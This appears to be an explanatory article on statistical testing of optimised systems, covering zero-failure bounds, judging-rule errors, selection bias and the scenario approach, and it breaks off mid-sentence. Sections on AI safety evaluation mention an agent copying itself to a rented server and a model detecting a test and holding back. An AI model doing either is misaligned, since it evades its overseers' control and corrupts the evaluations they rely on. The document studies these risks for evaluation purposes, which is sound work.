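# Testing whether an optimised solution behaves well across a vast range of situations

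## The range of situations and the claims a test can support

Testing for generalisation means checking whether something that works in a limited number of trials will also work in the far larger number of conditions it meets in use. Engineers check a bridge design against a few dozen load cases, but the finished bridge will face winds that nobody modelled. A neural network trained on recorded examples will likewise receive inputs that were not among them. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, adopts a definition of testing as running a finite set of cases selected from a domain that is usually infinite. Any claim about behaviour in use therefore goes beyond what the testers saw. How far it can safely go depends on how they picked the cases, how many they ran and what exactly they claim.

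The example here is a small robot that carries parcels along city pavements. The *solution* is whatever the optimisation produced, in this case the robot's driving policy, a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into steering and braking. A *situation* is one complete set of conditions in which the policy may have to act: the street, the weather, the load, the state of the wheels, and everything that people and vehicles nearby do during the trip. The *ensemble* is all the situations in which the policy should behave well. A *scenario* is a situation that the developers used for optimising or testing. A *failure* is behaviour that breaks the stated requirement in a given situation. For a restaurant robot, Chur and colleagues list requirements such as not crashing into people and not exceeding 0.8 metres per second.

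An ensemble may come with or without probabilities. The *operating distribution* supplies them: it is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, with dry pavements on most days, ice on a few, and a marching band perhaps once in the robot's working life. Given such a distribution, the *violation probability* of a solution x is

V(x) = P(δ ∈ Δ : x ∉ X_δ)

where δ is a situation, Δ is the ensemble and X_δ is the set of solutions that behave acceptably in δ. In words, V(x) is the chance that x fails in a situation picked at random. If V(x) = 0.001, the robot fails on one trip in a thousand in the long run. The formula appears in this form in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) and belongs to the scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory that computes a solution from randomly sampled scenarios and then bounds how often it will fail on new ones.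 *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) uses the term "ε-robust" for a solution whose V is at most ε.

V(x) depends on the operating distribution as well as the policy, so the same network will have one V in Phoenix and another in Oslo. The distribution can also depend on the solution. For example, pedestrians who learn that the robot always yields may start to step in front of it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) treats this case formally. V does not measure severity, so a scraped kerb and an injured child count equally if both break the requirement. It also does not show the pattern of the failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often at random.

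### Counting the situations

Suppose the developers describe each trip by twenty factors, such as rain, light, slope, crowd density and battery charge, and allow five values for each. That makes 5^20 combinations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A simulator that runs a thousand tests a second would take about 3,000 years to test them all. A simulator a thousand times as fast would take about three years, but adding five more factors would raise that to about 9,400 years.

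The count is also far too low. Slope and walking speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many values between any two. Trips also unfold over time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case for a self-driving car as the car's starting state and a sequence of states of the objects around it, and concludes that there are too many possible sequences to explore them all. If a single pedestrian walks on, stops or turns back each second, there are 3^60 possible sequences in one minute, about 4 × 10^28.

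Testing every combination of the listed factors still misses any factor that nobody listed. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a courier robot that meets an ice-cream van with a missile-shaped object on its roof, overreacts, and drives through a garden fence. A second courier leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and slides towards a group of children on snow, which its software has no plan for. If the developers left snow off their list of surfaces, none of the 9.5 × 10^13 combinations includes it.

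A vast range of situations can still be tested if the robot behaves the same way across large blocks of them, because one test per block is then enough. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. They argue that anyone who generalises from tested to untested situations relies on it, openly or not, and should have a theory of why it holds. For complex controllers, it often doesn't hold. Two natural versions are that a car which passes a harder test also passes easier ones of the same kind, and that a car which completes a manoeuvre from its starting point also completes it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues checked both on eight open autopilots, and most lacked these properties.

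### Four claims about a tested solution

After a month of simulation, the robot's developers might report that they found no failure, that the average score is good, that the failure rate is below some ε with a stated confidence, or that no failure exists in a specified set of situations. These claims sound similar but need quite different evidence.

"No failure was found" describes only the tests already run. Supporting it requires a list of the scenarios, the results and the rule for judging them, and it stays true even if every scenario was easy, such as an empty street in sunshine. A record with no failures, called a *clean sheet*, supports a numerical bound on V only if the way the testers chose the scenarios meets certain conditions.

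Before claiming a good average score, developers must decide which situations the average covers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work on evaluation statistics at the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, measured on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because it depends on which questions happened to be included in the set. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, two models could differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population. Similarly, if the robot completes 97% of 500 simulated trips, that figure describes only those 500. To use it as an estimate for the ensemble, the developers must have sampled the trips from the ensemble or be able to correct for how they chose them.

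A bound on the failure rate has the form "V(x) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − β". Here ε is the share of trips on which the robot may fail, so a robot that injures someone once in a million trips still satisfies V(x) ≤ 10^-5. The acceptable ε varies by industry, and for aviation Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. β allows for an unlucky draw of scenarios, which can miss the dangerous ones and make a bad policy look safe. In the simplest case, the testers draw the scenarios independently from the operating distribution, and none of those scenarios was used to produce the policy.

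The claim "no failure exists in this set" does not rely on sampling, and a single counterexample disproves it. To establish it, the developers must either run every member of a finite set or prove mathematically that it holds for all of them. They might prove, for instance, that the robot stops in time for every pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second and starts at least 3 metres away. This result holds for their model of the robot and its brakes, and does not cover a runner at 5 metres per second. The proof can still limit the failure rate, V(x). If the proven set accounts for 99.9% of real trips and the model is accurate, V(x) is at most 0.001, even if the robot fails on every other trip.

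The methods divide in a similar way. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents separate algorithms for finding failures, estimating the probability of failure, and formally analysing which states a system can reach.

### Average, tail and worst-case requirements

Before testing, someone has to decide what "behaving well across the ensemble" means. An average-case requirement limits the mean loss over all situations. A tail requirement limits the mean loss over the worst few per cent of them, called the conditional value at risk. A worst-case requirement limits the loss in the worst situation.

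The choice of summary statistic can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two policies each face 100 equally likely situations and are scored by how many seconds the robot blocks somebody's way, so lower is better. Policy A blocks nobody in 90 situations and blocks somebody for 50 seconds in each of the other 10. Policy B blocks somebody for 8 seconds in each of 99 situations and for 200 seconds in the last one.

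| Requirement on blocking time | Policy A | Policy B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all situations | 5.0 s | 9.9 s | A |
| Average over the worst tenth | 50 s | 27.2 s | B |
| Single worst situation | 50 s | 200 s | A |

The violation probability, V, is just as sensitive to the threshold the developers choose for failure. If blocking someone for more than 30 seconds counts as a failure, V is 0.10 for A and 0.01 for B. If the limit is 60 seconds, V falls to 0 for A and stays at 0.01 for B.

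In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and reward, and "safe" methods usually cap the expected cost of an episode (one complete run). Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in 10 has a mean of 10, within a budget of 25, even though one episode in ten reaches four times that budget. They ran policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 episodes per trained policy. The costliest tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the study is better evidence that tails are long than that good averages commonly hide them. The one clear case of a good average hiding a long tail was an algorithm with a mean cost of 19 and an average of 139 in its costliest tenth of episodes,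 and it barely performed the task.

Measuring a tail average takes many runs, since only the worst ones count towards it. Tail averages also add little to the ordinary average when imperfect runs are rarer than the chosen tail, as in cases described in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026). If only 2% of runs go wrong, the worst tenth contains all of them plus many perfect runs, so the tail average rises and falls with the ordinary average. A developer who worries about one-in-a-thousand disasters needs to look at a much narrower tail.

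The average over the tail equals the overall average when the tail includes every situation, and approaches the worst case as the tail narrows towards nothing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out this relation formally. A worst-case requirement is attractive because it needs only a set of situations, not their probabilities, but its usefulness then depends on which extreme situations the set includes. A lorry that mounts the pavement at speed will hit any robot, so if the set includes that lorry, every policy fails and the requirement no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Developers who want a usable worst-case requirement have to state which situations they exclude and justify the exclusions.

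### The rule for judging behaviour

Every test also needs a rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour was acceptable, which software engineers call an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a program that identifies leap years. The program correctly returns "no" for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A tester who thinks every fourth year is a leap year will mark this result as a failure, and will pass a faulty program that returns "yes".

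Some rules are mechanical, such as comparing the robot's speed with a limit of 0.8 metres per second. Judging whether it gave way to a pedestrian considerately requires interpretation, and *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that no objectively defined oracle exists for properties of this sort, such as fairness or appropriateness. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that when an agent is built on a language model, the same request can have many acceptable answers, so the rule must allow legitimate variation and still catch real errors.

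Errors in the rule pass into every later result in a way that one can calculate. Let s be the chance that the rule flags a real failure and f the chance that it flags acceptable behaviour. The failure rate that testers will measure, on average, is

s·V + f·(1 − V)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for success rates. Suppose the robot's true V is 0.001. A rule that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good trips gives a measured rate of about 0.011, eleven times the true value. A rule that catches 20% of failures and raises no false alarms gives 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty in the measured rate but doesn't correct this error.

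In practice, tests both pass bad solutions and fail good ones. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on a set of airline tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, because some tasks were deliberately impossible and the grading counted doing nothing as success. Wrongful rejection also occurs. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents from an automated generator of driving tests, in which 151 were the fault of the simulated vehicles around the tested car. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 programming problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a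 particular function name that the problem never mentioned. The audit covered only problems that looked hard, so the share for the whole benchmark may well be lower.

A faulty pass/fail rule alone can also make a test report no failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model that scored the conversations had often written down a suspected bug, but the developers had set the gate to respond only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks.

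If s and f are known, testers can correct the measured rate by computing V = (measured rate − f) / (s − f). The formula is undefined when s equals f, as it is with a gate that never flags anything. If s and f are unknown, testers have to estimate them from hand-labelled examples, and a precise result takes many. In one setting Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labelled examples narrow the uncertainty interval to a width of 0.1. That is narrow enough to tell a 70% success rate from a 90% one, but it is a hundred times wider than a V of one in a thousand.

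## What a run of tests without a failure shows

Suppose the robot's developers finish training, freeze the driving policy and run it on n trips, drawn independently from the operating distribution. The rule for judging the trips makes no mistakes, and it finds no failure. Write p for the policy's violation probability. Each test has a chance 1 − p of passing, and because the draws are independent, the chances multiply. The probability of a clean sheet is therefore

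(1 − p)^n

A policy that fails on one trip in a hundred has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing 100 tests in a row, so 100 passes are weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. The chance of passing 299 in a row is just under 5%.

Testers who want a bound on p work backwards. They choose β, the risk of error they will accept, and find the failure rate at which a clean sheet has exactly that probability. Solving (1 − p)^n = β gives the exact upper bound:

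p_max = 1 − β^(1/n)

At any rate above p_max a clean sheet would have been less likely than β, so the testers reject those rates with confidence 1 − β. For β = 0.05 there is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p_max is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The exact numbers of clean tests are:

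| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The 95% describes the test procedure. If a company runs 299 tests on each of a hundred policies that fail on 1% of trips, about five will pass every test. A policy that passes every test does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests.

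The test can also reject policies that meet the limit. A policy that fails on 0.5% of trips satisfies a 1% requirement, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trips. A policy needs a true failure rate of about 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower than the limit, to have a 90% chance of completing all 299 trips without a failure.

After a single failure, the developers need about 4,700 trips, instead of 2,995, to support a 0.1% bound. They can't restart the count, because a policy with a 1% failure rate will eventually complete 299 trips in a row without a failure, on average after about 1,900 tests.

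Correlated trips weaken the bound too. If the developers build 2,995 trips from about 120 street layouts with 25 small variations of each, trips on the same layout will tend to have the same result. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 3.4, so the 2,995 trips give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly.

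If the judging rule catches only a fifth of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The bound does not hold if the developers chose the policy because it did well on these same trips, or if real trips differ from the tested ones.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires ten times as many tests without a failure, so testing cannot prove that equipment with the strictest reliability requirements meets them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers computers that fly aircraft or control reactors. Engineers usually allowed such systems a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10^-9 for ten hours, a system runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails. Observing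 the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

A test that stops at the first failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure probability. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that this probability is at most 10^-9 per mission takes 3 billion missions without a failure, or 3.4 million years for one unit running ten-hour missions. Even the loosest requirement in the range, 10^-7 for a one-hour mission, takes 3,400 years with one unit, or 34 years with a hundred.

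Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the 10^-9 requirement drops to 1.3 years. The testing time depends on the number of independent demands on the system, and a flight controller handles ten or more a second.

They also examined two ways round the problem. The first is to record how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line through the data reaches the required 2.8 × 10^-15 after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

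The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. If joint failures occur once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing has a 92% chance of showing none.

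Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer had no reason beforehand to favour one failure rate over another, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand. For 95% assurance, the failure-free record must be 19 times as long as the future period. Even odds that a system will run for 10^9 hours without a failure require 10^9 failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years. Requirements this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at 10^-9 failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

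A bad repair can introduce a fault more serious than the one it removed, so confidence in a repaired program has to come largely from a new run of tests without a failure. Further testing also brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability, because programmers first find the faults that show up often. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

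In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective newsletter article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their argument but corrected a common misreading. They had set no fixed limit, though other writers had credited them with one, often a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. They held that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Cheap computing had also made very long simulated tests practical, which shifted the doubt to the simulator and the rule for judging results.

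A simulator that runs a thousand trips a second would finish 3 billion in 35 days. But if one real trip in a million includes something the simulator cannot represent, the robot might fail on all of those trips, so no number of simulated trips can show that its failure rate is below one in a million.

### Miles driven without a human driver

Road deaths are more frequent than the failures that aircraft designers have to exclude, but still rare enough to be hard to test for. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, treated each mile as a trial. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

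n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million

miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the figure to about 435 million miles. To show that a car with a 20% lower death rate really is better than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, takes about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, and the corresponding figures for them are 3.9 million failure-free miles and 161 million miles.

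Driverless fleets have since covered that kind of distance. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
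|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, found a similar result in a smaller sample in July 2026. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

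For injury crashes, including serious ones, this settles the comparison with average human drivers on the kinds of road and in the cities studied. The comparison for deaths remains open, because Waymo's most severe category combines them with incapacitating injuries, and at the national human rate only about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. With so few expected, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. The benchmark also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The total covers many software releases, so it reflects the development programme as a whole more than any one fixed policy.

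### Learning during a gradual release

Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, which suggests an answer to the infeasibility arguments. A developer can release a system on a small scale, monitor it and expand as the record grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for this purpose, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that society might set looser requirements early in a system's life, provided it openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk.

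Gradual release limits the damage, because the developer can stop at the first serious failure, but it doesn't make that failure unlikely. If a fleet has driven 1 million miles without a failure and an observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 275 chance that it will reach 275 million miles without one. Dividing the expansion into stages doesn't change this. The fleet has an even chance of getting from 1 million to 2 million miles and another even chance of getting from 2 million to 4 million, and the chances for all the stages multiply to 1 in 275. Anyone who expects the expansion to go well must be relying on other evidence, such as simulation results, design reviews or the record of an earlier version.

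Conservative Bayesian inference adds such evidence without claiming more than it supports. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it on the test results. Few engineers can justify a whole distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from an expert who makes a single claim about a system and is not certain of it. The method then takes the most pessimistic distribution that fits what the expert has stated.

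For the robot, suppose the engineers can defend one statement before testing: with probability θ, the policy's failure rate is at most g. They want to show that it is below a looser limit ε. The most pessimistic distribution places all of θ at exactly g, where good policies are likeliest to fail a test, and the remaining 1 − θ just above ε, where unacceptable policies are likeliest to pass. After n clean trips, the probability that the policy meets the limit is then at least

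θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^n]

With g = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, engineers need 830 clean trips to reach 95% if they start at θ = 0.9, 3,270 if they start at 0.5, and 5,710 if they start at 0.1. At θ = 0 the result stays at zero however many trips the robot completes, because the pessimist can always suppose that the true rate is just above the limit.

The prior helps less at the rates Butler and Finelli considered. Engineers who are 90% sure that a flight computer has no faults would still need about 750 million missions without a failure to support a 10^-9 limit, compared with 3 billion from testing alone. This reduces the testing by a factor of four, but a reduction of several orders of magnitude is needed. Only engineers who were already 95% sure that the computer had no faults could skip the testing.

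The source of θ therefore matters a great deal. A company might estimate it from previous products, but if it had made five and all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's estimate for the next one would be only 6/7, or 86%. The company would also have to know that the five had met their targets, which for very low failure rates is the original problem again. Formal proof is another possible source, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

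### Clean sheets for AI models

Before releasing an AI model, developers commonly have a red team try to make it produce harmful output, or run it on a standard list of harmful requests. Kaur applied the zero-failure arithmetic to eight such test suites. The *false-certification probability* is the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful responses produces none in the whole suite. It equals (1 − p)^n again, and recomputing it for three of the suites gives:

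| True harm rate | StrongREJECT (313 prompts) | AdvBench (520 prompts) | SafetyBench subset (2,100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, the number needed to keep the chance of falsely certifying a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% harm rate. This compares only the suites' sizes, since the harm rates are assumed and the suites measure different things. SafetyBench, for instance, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

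Kaur also asks how far a clean sheet should move somebody's opinion. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has harm rate p or half that rate. A clean sheet multiplies the odds on the worse rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and p = 1%, the factor is 0.07, and the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to 7%. With p = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. Every testing budget therefore has a boundary rate below which a run without a failure reduces the odds of the worse rate by less than half. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a laboratory could feasibly run, which gives a boundary of about 1.4 × 10^-5, or one harmful response in 72,000.

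That ceiling is an assumption, and a laboratory that can run a million independent prompts lowers the boundary tenfold. Independence may be harder to achieve than volume, since many prompts in these suites are variations on a few templates. A stricter judge can also help, because counting borderline responses as harmful raises the measured rate, perhaps above the boundary.

Kaur finds that, at a 1% harm rate, no harmful responses in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. Both results favour the safer model. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, so even one is fewer than expected. For rare harms, however, a single harmful response counts against the model and is stronger evidence than a run with none.

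A few attempts by a skilled red team can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that the team's procedure draws harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If the procedure draws none, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's invented example, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, so one attempt that draws no harmful output cuts the odds to a ninth. A passive list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same for a 0.1% harm rate.

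If q₀ is instead 0.85, the campaign still breaks nine unsafe models in ten, and its reported success rate looks just as impressive. But it breaks acceptable models almost as often, so a failed attempt only cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to two thirds of their previous value. Five failed attempts cut the odds to 13% of their original value, which is weaker evidence than one failed attempt by the first campaign. If q₀ equals q₁, a failed attempt is no evidence. Red teams often report their success rate against a model, but that rate doesn't measure the difference between q₀ and q₁.

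To estimate q₁, a laboratory can run the procedure on a reference model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur finds that almost no laboratories publish the result. The estimate will be too high if the target model detects that it is being tested and holds back. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

The unit of counting also matters. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each in response to the last answer, has made one attempt, and counting a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Prompts and responses can be confused in the same way. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that Anthropic's scoring rated worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report does not state how many of these were harmful. The reader can therefore estimate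 how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would see one.

### Tasks that take several steps

Some harms that worry AI developers require an agent to complete a chain of steps, such as renting a server, installing software on it and then copying itself there. Agents so rarely complete the whole chain that evaluators often split it into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one in turn and let it try a few times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what an absence of successes in such tests shows about an agent that keeps trying in real use.

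Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each made ten unaided tries at each of a task's four milestones and failed every time, which gives forty clean responses per model. Suppose society will accept at most a 1% chance that the agent completes the whole chain of milestones, and wants 97.5% confidence in that limit. On this record, the agent can make 169 attempts, each a try at one milestone, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it can make only 10.

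Both figures start from the same bound. Forty clean responses at 97.5% confidence are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per milestone, because (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. (An agent could be better at one milestone and worse at another, but equal rates give the worst case for the bounds behind both figures.)

An agent that loses everything when it fails must pass four milestones in a row. The chance of doing so from any given starting point is 0.0881^4, or about 0.00006. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where a run of four could start, so the chance of at least one such run is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound reaches 1% just after B = 169.

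An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes anywhere among its attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 possible sets of four, of which 7 are consecutive. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven. By 169 attempts, an agent with this success rate would almost certainly have finished.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. While the risk is small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk for the agent that starts over and multiplies it by about sixteen for the agent that keeps its progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that to certify a million attempts at a risk of one in 10,000, evaluators need about 1,200 clean responses in the first case and 16 million in the second. Real tasks can fall in between, because only some milestones save progress. An agent that can save its files and resume is closer to the second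 case.

All these numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. At every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than its chance in the prepared test. The tests do not check this assumption. It could be false if the agent learns from its failures, finds a route that skips a milestone, or has left itself notes or tools that the evaluators' prepared starting point lacks.

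A shared cause can break the assumption even if the average success rate at each milestone is right. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent happens on an approach that works for every milestone, and in the rest it fails at all of them. Each milestone, tested in a fresh run, then has an 8.8% success rate. The chance of completing all four in one campaign is also 8.8%, about 1,500 times the 0.006% from multiplying the four rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite 2024 findings by Højmark and colleagues that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

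## How choosing the best performer on the tested scenarios distorts the result

The zero-failure bound applies to a policy fixed before testing. In practice, developers often train many candidates, run them all on the same scenarios and keep the best. Suppose the robot's developers test 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true failure rate of 5% per trip, on the same 100 scenarios. Any one candidate has a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of passing every scenario, so on average about six of the 1,000 will. For each of those six, the formula for a fixed policy gives a failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence, although the true rate is still 5%.

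The scenarios here are independent draws from the operating distribution, and the judging rule makes no mistakes. The bound is wrong because the developers looked at the results before choosing which policy to apply it to. A fluke with a probability of 0.6% is unlikely for a policy chosen in advance, but almost certain to happen to at least one of 1,000 policies that fail independently.

Selection can still be worthwhile if the candidates differ. Suppose ten of the 1,000 policies fail on only 0.1% of trips and the other 990 fail on 5%. About nine of the good policies and six of the bad ones will pass all 100 scenarios. A developer who picks one of these at random gets a good policy about 60% of the time, compared with 1% before testing. The other 40% of the time, the chosen policy fails on 5% of trips, but its test results are identical to those of a good one.

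### Correcting for the number of candidates

If a policy's violation probability is above ε, its chance of passing N independent scenarios is less than (1 − ε)^N. With K such policies, the chance that at least one passes them all is at most the sum of the K separate chances, K(1 − ε)^N. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most K·e^(−εN). Requiring that to be no more than β and taking logarithms gives

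N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/β)) / ε

For a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 300 scenarios for one candidate, 991 for a thousand and 1,682 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 230 scenarios. For the 1,000 candidates tested on 100 scenarios, the corrected upper bound is 9.9%, which is consistent with the true rate of 5%.

The correction holds even if the candidates resemble each other, but it is then stricter than necessary because near-copies tend to pass and fail together. K must include the candidates that the developers tested and discarded, and the list of candidates must exist before anyone looks at the scenarios.

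Training violates that last condition. An optimiser uses the scenarios to pick one policy from all those its parameters could represent, so K must count all of them. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent 2^(16 billion) policies. For ε = 1%, the formula requires about 1.1 trillion scenarios.

### The scenario approach

For some problems the scenario approach needs far fewer, because it counts the scenarios that determined the solution instead of the solutions that were possible. Suppose the developers have to choose a single number, the distance the robot keeps from people in front of it. They want it as short as possible, but never shorter than the robot's stopping distance, which varies with the load and the surface. They would proceed as follows:

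1. Draw N trips independently from the operating distribution and record the stopping distance on each.
2. Choose the shortest following distance that is sufficient on all N trips, which is the longest stopping distance recorded.
3. Count the *support constraints*, the scenarios whose removal would change the solution. Here there is one, the trip with the longest stopping distance.
4. Use the count, or an upper limit on it, to bound the violation probability V.

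In this example, the chosen distance is too short on more than a share ε of future trips only if all N sampled trips fell outside the worst ε of the distribution. This has probability (1 − ε)^N, the same as for a solution fixed in advance, so the developers can optimise one number without weakening the bound.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extended this to problems with d adjustable numbers, or variables. The problem must be *convex*, meaning that if two solutions meet a requirement, so does every mixture of the two, and that the cost has no separate valleys in which an optimiser could get stuck. For the solution x* that minimises the cost while satisfying all N scenarios, they proved that

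P(V(x*) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The probability on the left is over the random draw of the scenarios. The sum on the right is the chance of getting fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. An optimised solution with d variables therefore gets the same bound as a fixed solution that failed d − 1 of its N tests. The result holds for any operating distribution, and the developers don't need to know which one they have.

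For ten variables and β = 10^-5, the theorem requires these numbers of scenarios:

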